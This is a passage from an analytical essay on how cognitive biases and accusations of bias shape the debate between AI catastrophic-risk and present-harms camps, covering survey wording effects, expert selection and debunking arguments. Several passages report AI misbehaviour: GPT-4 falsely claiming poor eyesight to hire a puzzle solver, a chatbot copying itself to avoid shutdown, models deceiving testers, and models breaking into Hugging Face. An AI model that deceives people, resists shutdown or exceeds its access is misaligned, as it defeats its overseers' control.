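The public's first answer would make AI extinction one of the worst problems in the world, while the second would make it less serious than bee stings. Most respondents probably had no number in mind, only a sense that extinction was very unlikely, and they chose whatever counted as very unlikely on the scale in front of them. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, so 2% seems low. Next to the odds of becoming president, a number has to be much smaller to seem low.

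This affects how to read the earlier surveys. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' research also gave extinction a 5% chance, but did not want to make preventing it the top priority. If that person really believes the chance is closer to one in 15 million, scope insensitivity is not needed to explain the ranking.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which of them lowered the answers. Research on health risks suggests that format can affect how likely a risk seems. *1-in-X bias* reports five experiments with 975 adults, who judged a disease more likely when they read its risk as "1 in X" than when the same risk had a larger numerator. Pighin (2023) describes similar results outside medicine. For example, more people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a 3.7% chance.

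This bias could help explain the result of the extinction survey, although the two findings look like opposites. Those participants were reading a probability, whereas the college graduates in the survey had to produce one. If "1 in 1,000" feels more likely than 0.1%, a person who wants to express the same faint possibility will choose a larger X, which lowers the stated probability. It is hard to believe that this accounts for a factor of 600,000, and the examples probably explain a large part of the difference.

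Availability may contribute to the format effect. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, found that people could picture a 1-in-X ratio more easily and said that examples came to mind more easily. But the bias appeared with both COVID-19 and the obscure infection anaplasma, so it does not seem to depend on how familiar the danger is.

Researchers could separate the two causes by randomly assigning people to four groups: percentages alone, percentages with examples, odds alone, and odds with examples. The examples should vary too, because a list of fairly likely events, such as a die landing on five, might raise the answers as much as the lightning and presidency examples lowered them.

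### Whether experts would answer differently too

Apparently no one has published a test of the odds version on AI experts or superforecasters. One of the Institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less than the public, because most experts already had an opinion about extinction and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the odds format divided the experts' 3% by only 100, their estimate would be 0.03%, and the expected loss would fall from 240 million deaths to 2.4 million.

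The tournament's results give some support to the employee's view. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the median AI expert put it at 0.02%. Many forecasters were therefore able to go well below 1% on a percentage scale. This makes it harder to dismiss their figures for 2100 as a product of the scale, but they might still have given different figures if asked for odds.

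Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The Forecasting Research Institute still listed better methods for such forecasts as future work when it reviewed the tournament's accuracy. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares two answer formats, but neither is the odds format, and its 1,147 participants were not recruited as experts.

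### Wording effects among AI researchers

Other changes of wording do affect specialists. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey, conducted in late 2023, randomly assigned people to different versions of the questions. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that this will happen because humans cannot control advanced AI.

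AI cannot be more likely to cause extinction through loss of control than to cause it at all, because loss of control is only one way it could do so. The higher estimate for loss of control looks like the conjunction fallacy again, since the added detail makes extinction easier to imagine. The size of the difference is less certain, because many people answer in round numbers and a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%.

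A third group answered the first question with a time limit of 100 years. Their median was also 5%, although the original question had no time limit. This could be because the researchers expect the danger to come within a century if it comes at all, or because they paid little attention to the time limit.

Grace and colleagues found a larger inconsistency in forecasts of AI progress. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but those asked when machines could fully take over every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify. Some may have thought of jobs that people will want a human to do, such as priest or judge, but they were asked to consider only what is feasible.

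The dates also depend on whether survey designers name a year and ask for a probability, or name a probability and ask for a year. Consistent respondents would give the same dates either way, but AI researchers tend to predict later dates when the question names the year. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could come to have experiences, also split its respondents between these two formats. Its instructions explain what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, and that anything under 50% is more likely not to happen, but not how to tell 1% from 0.001%, which is the distinction that matters most for extinction.

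These effects changed experts' extinction estimates by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 600,000 for the public's answers. But Grace and colleagues did not test the change that shifted the public's answers so much. They did show that people who know a great deal about AI can still give probabilities that contradict one another, so a single figure from an expert survey needs a wide margin of error on both sides.

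### Who becomes an expert

Experts may also differ from other people because of who enters a field. Someone who already fears extinction is more likely to take a job in AI safety, just as someone who is angry about discrimination is more likely to study biased software. Their later concern is therefore not independent evidence that the problem they work on is serious.

There is good evidence of selection in the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible, and reducing extinction risk is one of its main causes. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk.

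Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Only 20% of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. Because experts estimated severity only in their own fields, selection could inflate the figures for both present harms and catastrophic risk. Such inflation could partly explain why even unfair discrimination and toxic content stayed above 5%.

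Experts' daily work could separately affect their estimates. An auditor who examines hiring programs sees one unfair decision after another, and a safety researcher who designs tests to provoke deception sees models deceive. Neither spends much time on cases in which nothing goes wrong. One Delphi expert, explaining a high rating for discrimination, wrote "I see this on my research in AI fairness and safety". Examples like these come to mind easily, but they are also the reason to ask an expert, and seeing them often leads to error only if the expert forgets how unusual the sample is.

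Two results from the tournament hint that exposure to AI is not the main cause of the experts' concern. First, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, though not all of them studied those risks. This suggests that their estimates reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. Second, nuclear experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was about eight, so whatever made specialists more pessimistic than generalists seems to have had a similar effect for nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945.

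Selection can also make experts less worried, which may partly explain the low risk ratings from the academics in Brauner and colleagues' survey. A panel of engineers and a panel of safety researchers could therefore disagree for reasons that predate their expertise. To separate selection from exposure, researchers would have to survey doctoral students in both fields during their first month and again five years later. A gap in the first survey would suggest selection, while one that appeared only in the second would suggest that their work had changed their views. Researchers would still have to examine the students' reasons to tell whether they had learned something about the risks or were giving too much weight to memorable examples.

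## How each camp uses the biases against the other

Writers in both camps often mix accusations of bias with accusations of self-interest. The first kind of accusation is that people misjudge a danger, usually without noticing, and the second is that they gain money, votes or status from how others see it. An AI executive who fears extinction because of old films has made a mistake, but one who talks about extinction to impress investors may judge the risk accurately.

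### Why extinction gets too little attention

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if an existential risk was real, more people weren't doing something about it. His 2008 chapter lists possible answers, most of them biases. They include availability, the affect heuristic, and the many films people have watched in which somebody saves the world. He also mentions that people give to charity for a feeling of moral satisfaction, which they may get more easily from other causes.

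To illustrate scope insensitivity, Yudkowsky quotes Albert Szent-Györgyi, the discoverer of vitamin C, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a hundred million deaths. Yudkowsky thinks extinction also puts people in a different frame of mind. He had met people who would never hurt a child but who wondered whether humanity deserved to survive when extinction came up. He called this an anecdote and asked for experiments, and Schubert and colleagues published some 11 years later.

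Besides the four tendencies, the chapter covers the bystander effect. In a well-known experiment, smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two people whom the researchers had secretly told to ignore it. Yudkowsky suggests that people respond to the risk of extinction the same way. They check whether others are alarmed while trying to look calm themselves, so everyone takes the others' calm as a sign that there is no emergency.

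The philosopher Toby Ord gives economics and politics more weight in *The Precipice* (2020). Protection from extinction benefits every country and later generation, so each government has a reason to leave the cost to others, and the benefits rarely arrive before the next election. Ord also cites availability bias and scope insensitivity. For example, people tend to think of nuclear war simply as a disaster, so they fail to distinguish a war that would kill millions from one that could end civilization.

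Campaigners have taken up the same ideas. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, cites the availability heuristic on its website, arguing that nobody can see an extinction before it is too late, while everybody has heard predictions of the end of the world that turned out to be wrong. It also attributes the charge that scientists who warn of extinction are self-interested to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. It argues that a person who feels safe and then hears such a warning can relieve the discomfort by deciding that technology companies pay the scientists, or that the scientists want attention.

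In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares accuse AI researchers of what psychologists call optimism bias, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. People with this bias overestimate the chance of a good result and underestimate the chance of a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such optimism normal in any new science. But they think the world will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligent system, and that AI scientists are in denial about how hard it will be.

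Everyday use of AI may also make people think less about extinction. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how prominent the subject had been a few years earlier, and how people had then "moved on" to using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. The passage does not name a bias, but availability would predict the change, since people who use a chatbot every day can easily recall many harmless examples. Six months later, Coxon's resignation put extinction back in the headlines.

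### "Big bang, low bar"

Another complaint is that critics of the catastrophic-risk camp look only at how likely a disaster is and forget how bad it would be. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) said this of a 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

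Price thinks well-educated people overlook the principle that higher stakes justify acting on smaller probabilities, because it has no catchy slogan like "correlation is not causation". He offers his title as one. Overlooking the size of a loss when deciding whether to take it seriously is close to scope insensitivity, though Price doesn't accuse Nature's editors of that or any other bias from the psychology literature.

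His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had argued for hours that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in freezing weather. A NASA official told them he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay the launch, and their own managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

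Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that risk is around one in ten million per flight. If AI had a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss would be 800 deaths. Hubinger's risk estimate of more than 10% is over a million times Price's limit.

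Price also argues that the two sides should meet different standards of proof. Hospitals admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks that, similarly, anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction must be far more certain than someone who wants to investigate it. He doubts that Nature had the expertise to be that certain, given that leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell were among those raising the alarm.

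Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe, a point Loi and colleagues later made against expected loss. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people have to work with rough expert judgments whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The second objection, Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could block any project by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price calls this reasonable and says any practical answer must depend on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But he does not think it applies to AI, because the probabilities AI experts give are "very far from tiny".

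This reply works if the right estimate is the AI experts' 3%. It fails if the right estimate is the one in 30 million that members of the public gave when asked for odds, because that is below even Price's aviation limit. Price and a skeptic who accepts the lower figure could agree on the principle and still disagree about AI.

Price wants the same community to work on present harms and AI catastrophe, and does not conclude that present harms should come second. He calls the recent polarization an unnecessary distraction.

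### Films and fluent machines

The biases that members of the present-harms camp describe usually involve fiction. In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about advanced AI, Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems.

A more precise version of this point predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars in fields including computing, literature and social science. One of them praised the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. This scholar said the stories made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that didn't mean it was the greatest risk. The scholar was describing availability almost exactly, though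 without using the term.

The scholars disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that the topic drew attention away from other things. They mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other science fiction film. One wondered how people would feel about AI if their first AI story had been *WALL-E*, about a friendly robot that cleans up after humans. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what professionals believe about popular stories, not the stories themselves. Their interviews are good evidence that scholars make this charge but cannot show that films changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

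Yudkowsky, from the other camp, made a similar complaint in 2008 that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence". He thought people recall a film as though it were a case from history, even though they know it is fiction. The two camps therefore agree that films distort the debate but disagree about what people would believe without them.

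Other critics think people fear AI because it talks so well. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines two stories that famous speakers have told. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a person online to solve a visual puzzle that keeps out bots, and had falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. Transcripts of the test show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and an account, and prompted it when it lost track of the task.

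The other story came from Hinton, who told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want researchers to shut it down. In the transcripts the essay cites, researchers had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and had given it an email explaining how to copy itself. Hinton said he had relied on a different document, a report by Anthropic on one of its models. He also defended the general argument that any sufficiently intelligent system that can set its own subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

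The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed, pointing out that if you ask somebody for a cup of coffee, they don't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them. She thinks people imagine that chatbots have a survival instinct because chatbots use language so effectively. Nobody worries that Sora, a video generator, will resist being switched off. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for attributing human thoughts and feelings to something that isn't human.

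But Mitchell does worry about AI. She told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to people's bank accounts could have "catastrophic effects" even if they were only playing a role. The essay appeared in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so neither Mitchell nor Hinton could comment on that case.

### Accusations about money and motives

Much of the present-harms camp's best-known writing contains few charges of bias. Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender begin their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They argue that companies steer regulators away from such harms toward "imaginary scenarios" and that these companies support their claims with research that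 outsiders cannot check. Hanna and Bender also say that people mistake fluent text for understanding, which resembles Mitchell's point, but most of the article is about hype and corporate interests.

Bender has continued the argument. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says current AI has little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction, and that companies exploit people's ideas about intelligence to make their products seem more human. This combines both kinds of charge, because companies profit from the public's error.

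The Nature editorial, as Price quotes it, similarly compared talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

Other critics have since developed the charge of self-interest:

- Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers whose executives met in New York in December 1953. The cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with possible future risks.
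- The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes Anthropic's statement of June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. It treats such announcements as "fear, uncertainty and doubt" that companies spread to win public trust.
- The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accuses companies of "doom trolling". He wants them to explain the benefits of their products and justify the costs, as other consumer businesses do.

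None of these arguments depends on a finding about risk perception, and testing them would require different evidence. An experiment can show whether a vivid story raises people's estimate of a danger. Finding out whether a company exaggerates danger for profit would require its internal messages and lobbying records, or at least a comparison of what it tells investors and what it tells regulators. The charge also applies to fewer people. It fits a chief executive better than it fits a university professor with no shares in an AI company.

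Price expected accusations of this kind. He wrote that safety experts often tell people what they don't want to hear, and that those whose budgets or plans suffer from the advice have reasons to attack the experts' character. He advised decision-makers to ignore such attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. By the same reasoning, a researcher on present harms who loses funding to extinction research has an interest in dismissing that research.

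The catastrophic-risk camp also uses arguments about self-interest, mostly to explain why companies keep building systems that their own leaders call dangerous. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the idea that each person in the industry gains power and fame by joining the race, even though together they may destroy the world. They think this explanation is "somewhat overdoing things", and mention it partly because some people at AI companies use it to justify taking part.

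### How often podcast guests accuse others of bias

Published attacks are a poor guide to how common these arguments are, because writers who want attention have reason to make sharp accusations. Long conversations offer a different sample. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview program that has featured many AI researchers and executives.

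Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. Koçak and colleagues call such a sequence of premises a reasoning chain. Two people then checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196 of them. The researchers grouped the chains about existential risk by the cause or mechanism each relied on. The table shows the groups that involve claims about people's psychology or motives, and one about distraction.

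| Claim | Made by | Chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complacency and denial delay work on AI safety | Pessimists | 6 |
| There are no second chances, and humanity tends to respond only to immediate crises | Pessimists | 3 |
| Fiction and culture condition people to fear AI | Optimists | 2 |
| Talk of existential risk comes from status anxiety | Optimists | 1 |
| Fear of doom causes harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns | Optimists | 4 |

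The first group includes an availability argument, that people become complacent because there has been no catastrophe, and the charge that researchers avoid unsettling thoughts or censor themselves. In the second group, the remark about immediate crises is only one step in an argument that the first failure could be the last. Each entry summarizes several chains, so the remark may not have come from all three of those speakers.

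In the two chains about fiction, the causes are a century of stories about robot takeovers and the tendency to see robots as more human and intelligent than they are. According to the chain about status anxiety, prominent men in science are used to being the smartest people around them, and a more intelligent machine threatens their identity. The last row is close to the distraction hypothesis, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not support.

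Such arguments were rare. The first four rows of the table account for 12 of the 216 entries for chains in the full list for existential risk, or about 6%. Most guests argued about the technology. The most common pessimistic argument, found in 14 chains, was that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. The most common optimistic argument, found in 10, was that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

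Koçak and colleagues also compared pairs of guests with opposing conclusions to find where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, about two-thirds of these points of divergence concerned forecasts or what causes what, and only 11% concerned values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover if something went badly wrong.

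The optimists on this list are not the same people as the present-harms camp. Four of their chains held that the real danger was AI worsening problems such as bias, fraud and misinformation, but others gave reasons to expect AI to turn out well. The podcast also focuses on science and technology, and guests may be too polite to call their colleagues irrational on air. A collection of newspaper columns or social media posts would probably contain more accusations.

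### Writers who apply the biases in both directions

Some authors use the same biases to explain errors on both sides. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that people would remember both "AI Detects Disease Faster" and "Killed by Generative AI" as headlines because of the emotions they arouse. They also discuss representativeness. If algorithmic bias is in the news more than other problems for a while, people may treat it as typical of everything that can go wrong with AI and give other problems too little attention.

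Davies and Roy-Stang see a similar danger inside companies. A team about to release a product may fix the harms that come to mind first and never set broader safety goals. They recommend that teams list many possible risks before choosing which to work on. This could help either camp, since the longer list might include an overlooked way of losing control of the system or harm to a group of users left out of testing.

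These are predictions, not findings. Davies and Roy-Stang chose biases from existing lists because they seemed relevant to AI, dropped the ones with less convincing evidence, and then worked out what effects the rest might have. They propose ways to test the predictions, such as asking people how they first heard about advanced AI and how positive or negative that first account was, then seeing whether the answers predict their current opinions.

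Scope insensitivity can make people worry too little about a large harm or too much about a small one. People who fear extinction may accept this and still worry more about underestimating the risk, because nobody would be alive to correct that mistake afterward.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes two people who both judge AI by the examples in front of them, so each would have reason to think the other was biased. One is an ordinary user who finds AI sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't understand the hype. The other works at Anthropic, watches AI improve all day, and spends evenings and weekends with colleagues who talk about curing cancer or the end of humanity.

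Yudkowsky, whose chapter did much to start this line of argument, ended it by warning readers to "be very careful not to have too much fun accusing others of biases". He was particularly worried about research on overconfidence, because people are tempted to apply it only to their opponents. Someone who learns that experts are often too sure of themselves, he argued, should become less sure of their own opinions too. He used one of his own forecasts as an example. It had given a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and by 2008 he considered it "complete gibberish".

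## Whether a biased origin counts against a concern

Suppose a critic is right that someone fears extinction by AI because of films they watched as a teenager. The films had no effect on what AI systems can do, so the danger is unchanged, but the person may now have reason to be less sure of it. Philosophers call this kind of challenge a debunking argument and, according to *Debunking arguments* (2019), use it in disputes about subjects as varied as mathematics, religion and color.

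### The premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of somebody who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. The belief might be true, but anyone who knows it came from a coin has no reason to keep it. Applied to a concern about AI, the argument goes like this:

1. A bias produced the concern.
2. The bias does not track the truth, so it would have produced the concern whether or not the danger was real.
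3. Therefore, the concern deserves less credence.

Kahane's version draws the stronger conclusion that the belief is unjustified. The weaker conclusion suits risk estimates better, because people can hold an estimate with more or less confidence.

### Did a bias produce the concern?

A bias in a belief's history counts against the belief only if it explains the belief so completely that good reasons played no part. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have become interested in physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no reason to doubt relativity.

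Kahane also mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or it may have led him to look for reasons that then sustained the belief. Similarly, a researcher who first heard of rogue AI from *The Terminator* and then spent ten years testing models can now base the concern on test results, and an auditor who took up the work after reading one upsetting story about a hiring program can rely on the audits. This defense fails if the person only looked for evidence that confirmed the original belief.

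Research on AI rarely supports such a strong causal claim. Headlines about extinction changed opinions only slightly in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and dread explained less than a quarter of the variation in people's risk ratings of generative AI in the Italian survey. Experiments also compare groups, so they cannot show how much of one person's concern came from a headline.

### Does the bias track the truth?

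Most heuristics have some connection with the truth, unlike a coin flip. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, an essay on Slovic's research, calls it "hardly irrational" to rely on the availability heuristic when buying insurance, because the past is often the best guide people have. It can also cause serious mistakes, as when people drop their flood insurance after a few dry years.

How well availability tracks the truth therefore depends on where the examples come from. People remember the Hugging Face break-in because it happened. A memory of *The Terminator* is more like the coin, since the studio could have made the film whether or not AI was dangerous. The chatbot lawsuits fall in between. Families have a reason to sue only if something went wrong, but newspapers favor the most striking cases.

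Scope insensitivity is harder to judge this way, because it affects how much people care and not only what they believe. A critic who says that someone cares too little about a million victims has to assume that there is a correct amount to care. Kahane similarly argues that using evolution to debunk moral beliefs presupposes objective truths about value, because otherwise there would be nothing for a biased person to get wrong.

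Kahane thinks debunking has the most force against beliefs that rest on intuition alone. Someone's unsupported feeling that extinction is uniquely bad, or that it isn't, is therefore easier to debunk than their estimate of whether a model could escape its controls. The estimate rests partly on arguments and tests that other people can check.

A debunking argument can discredit more than its author intended. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments, if they work at all, would overturn far more of people's values than their proponents want to reject. The same problem arises with dread, which contributes to fear of nuclear war as well as fear of AI. A critic who rejects the fear of AI merely because dread is involved would have to reject the fear of nuclear war too.

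### What a successful debunking shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what follows when both premises are true. Here the new evidence is that an expert is alarmed:

odds after = odds before × P(alarmed if the danger is real) / P(alarmed if it is not)

Suppose the danger has a 10% chance of being real based on the other evidence (odds of 1 to 9), and the expert would be alarmed 60% of the time if it were real. The table shows how much the alarm should count, depending on how often the expert would be alarmed if the danger were not real.

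| Chance of alarm if the danger is not real | Ratio | Probability of danger after hearing the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 60% | 1 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the expert would be alarmed equally often whether or not there was a danger, so the alarm is no evidence and the probability goes back to the 10% that the other evidence supports. It would drop below 10% only if the expert were *more* likely to be alarmed when there was no danger. Most biases probably belong in the middle row, where they weaken a person's testimony without making it worthless.

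Parfit reasoned similarly about people's preference for their pain to be in the past rather than the future. Evolution would have given people this preference even if it were not justified, so the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. This leaves open whether it is justified.

The calculation works the same way for people who are not worried. If an engineer would be optimistic about a new model whether or not it was safe, the optimism is no evidence of safety. Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations. In that case, both sides' opinions should be set aside and the question judged on the remaining evidence.

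### Two invented hazards

Debunking a priority is more complicated, because two distortions can work against each other. Suppose hazard A is certain to harm 100,000 people over a decade, while hazard B has a 1% chance of killing 80 million. If, for simplicity, we count deaths and other harms equally, the expected number of victims is 100,000 for A and 800,000 for B, so B is eight times as bad.

Few people will feel the difference this way. The exponent *b* from the experiments on victims describes how strongly concern rises with their number, and probability weighting can make a 1% chance count like a 4% chance. B would have 800 times as many victims as A, so the comparison is:

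concern about B / concern about A = w × 800^b

Here w is the weight a person gives to the 1% chance. An exponent of 0.5 means that concern grows with the square root of the number of victims.

| Exponent b | Weight w | Concern about A | Concern about B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (proportional) | 0.01 | 100,000 | 800,000 | B by 8 to 1 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.01 | 316 | 89 | A by 3.5 to 1 |
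| 0.5 (square root) | 0.04 | 316 | 358 | B by 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.32 (as for war deaths) | 0.04 | 40 | 14 | A by 2.9 to 1 |

Scope insensitivity favors A and probability weighting favors B, so the net effect depends on the size of each. With a weight of 0.04, the ranking changes at an exponent of about 0.48. A person with both distortions may still rank the hazards correctly, so showing that someone is insensitive to scope is not enough to show that their ranking is wrong.

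Correcting only one distortion can make things worse. Someone in the third row slightly prefers to deal with B, which matches the ranking by expected numbers. If a probability course taught this person to treat 1% as 1% but left their scope insensitivity unchanged, they would move to the second row and prefer A by 3.5 to 1.

All this assumes that B's probability is 1%. B has the higher expected number of victims only if its probability is above one in 800. A person who puts it at one in 10,000 expects 8,000 victims from B and has a good reason, unrelated to bias, to deal with A first. The comparison also counts the harms equally. If most of A's victims lose money instead of their lives, B's lead at 1% is larger than 8 to 1.

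To show that someone's ranking is biased, a critic therefore needs an independent estimate of the probability. The two camps disagree about that probability for AI catastrophe. A critic who uses 10% to show that the present-harms camp is biased has assumed most of what that camp denies. The same is true of a critic who uses one in a million against the catastrophic-risk camp.

### Good and bad reasons to call an opponent biased

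Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines several ways to conclude that an opponent is biased. One is to reason, roughly, that my view is correct, so my opponent is wrong, and since my opponent is informed and intelligent, the mistake must come from bias. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let people dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, even someone who knew much more, and so never change their minds.

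Attributing a belief to bias is more reasonable when the evidence for one side is overwhelming. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen photographs of the Earth from space, so something other than a lack of evidence must explain what they believe. The evidence may be this strong for some narrow claims about AI, such as the claim that deepfakes have harmed people. It is not this strong for any estimate of the probability of extinction.

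Another approach is to show that something that tends to bias people's judgment applies to the person in question. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, the man in the next seat says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, then turns out to be Aksel's father. Listeners can give his opinion less weight without assuming that Kirsten was better.

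But they also have to consider anything that might counteract the bias. If the father is a professional judge trained to avoid favoritism, listeners can no longer assume that he is biased. Shares in an AI company are a reason to discount an executive's assurances, and years of watching models deceive testers may be a reason to discount a safety researcher's alarm. But listeners should discount either person's claims less if that person has a record of accurate forecasts or has published results that went against their own interests.

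Ballantyne concludes that dismissing opponents as biased is reasonable less often than people would like. He wants principled methods for judging bias, which people would also have to apply to themselves.

### The bias blind spot

People find it hard to apply such methods to themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight well-known biases to 24 Stanford students, using neutral words such as "tendency" instead of "bias". They asked the students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

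Because Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, Pronin and her colleagues asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. These students still rated themselves less biased (5.05, compared with 5.85 for their classmates), but the gap was smaller and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. Travelers waiting at San Francisco's airport also considered themselves less biased than the other travelers there.

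Pronin and colleagues connect this to how people explain disagreement. Most people assume that they see the world as it is and that any open-minded person would see it the same way. When somebody disagrees with them, they often attribute the disagreement to bias. Telling people about a bias may not help them recognize it in themselves. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read about how this tendency could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

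Larger replications in the United States and Hong Kong later found the blind spot again. Carnegie Mellon University describes five further experiments whose researchers concluded that it affects everyone. Scientists have the blind spot too. *Biases in ecological research*, a survey of ecologists, found that they thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. The survey did not include AI researchers, but it gives no reason to think that a long career makes experts better at noticing their own biases.

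Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found a similar gap in their first two studies, especially among people who strongly believed that biases exist. So people who like to explain disagreements by bias may be among the most likely to exempt themselves. The gap faded in a third study, in which participants predicted their own and other people's thoughts and behavior at the same time.

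Research on a related belief gives this remedy some support. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports that people considered themselves less predictable than others when each person judged only themselves or only others, but that the difference was much weaker or absent when they judged both. The remedy may still be unreliable, because travelers in the airport survey compared themselves directly with others and still claimed to be less biased. People may find it harder to exempt themselves when they predict what they would do in a specific situation than when they rate themselves on a general tendency.

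Despite the blind spot, a person who is wrong about their own objectivity can still be right that films have influenced an opponent's views too much. But a person's report that they checked themselves for bias and found none is poor evidence that they are unbiased, whichever camp they belong to.

Learning about biases can make people's reasoning worse. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking arguments they disliked than ones they agreed with, and this tendency was stronger among those who knew more about politics, because they had more material for objections. Students' views became more extreme after they read an apparently balanced set of arguments.

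Yudkowsky's warning about accusing others of bias rests partly on this result. Someone who looks for flaws only in unwelcome arguments becomes slower to change their mind with every flaw they learn to recognize. In the dispute over AI, a reader who learns about probability neglect can use it to dismiss every warning about extinction, and a reader who learns about scope insensitivity can use that to dismiss every complaint about discrimination.

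### Group values instead of shared biases

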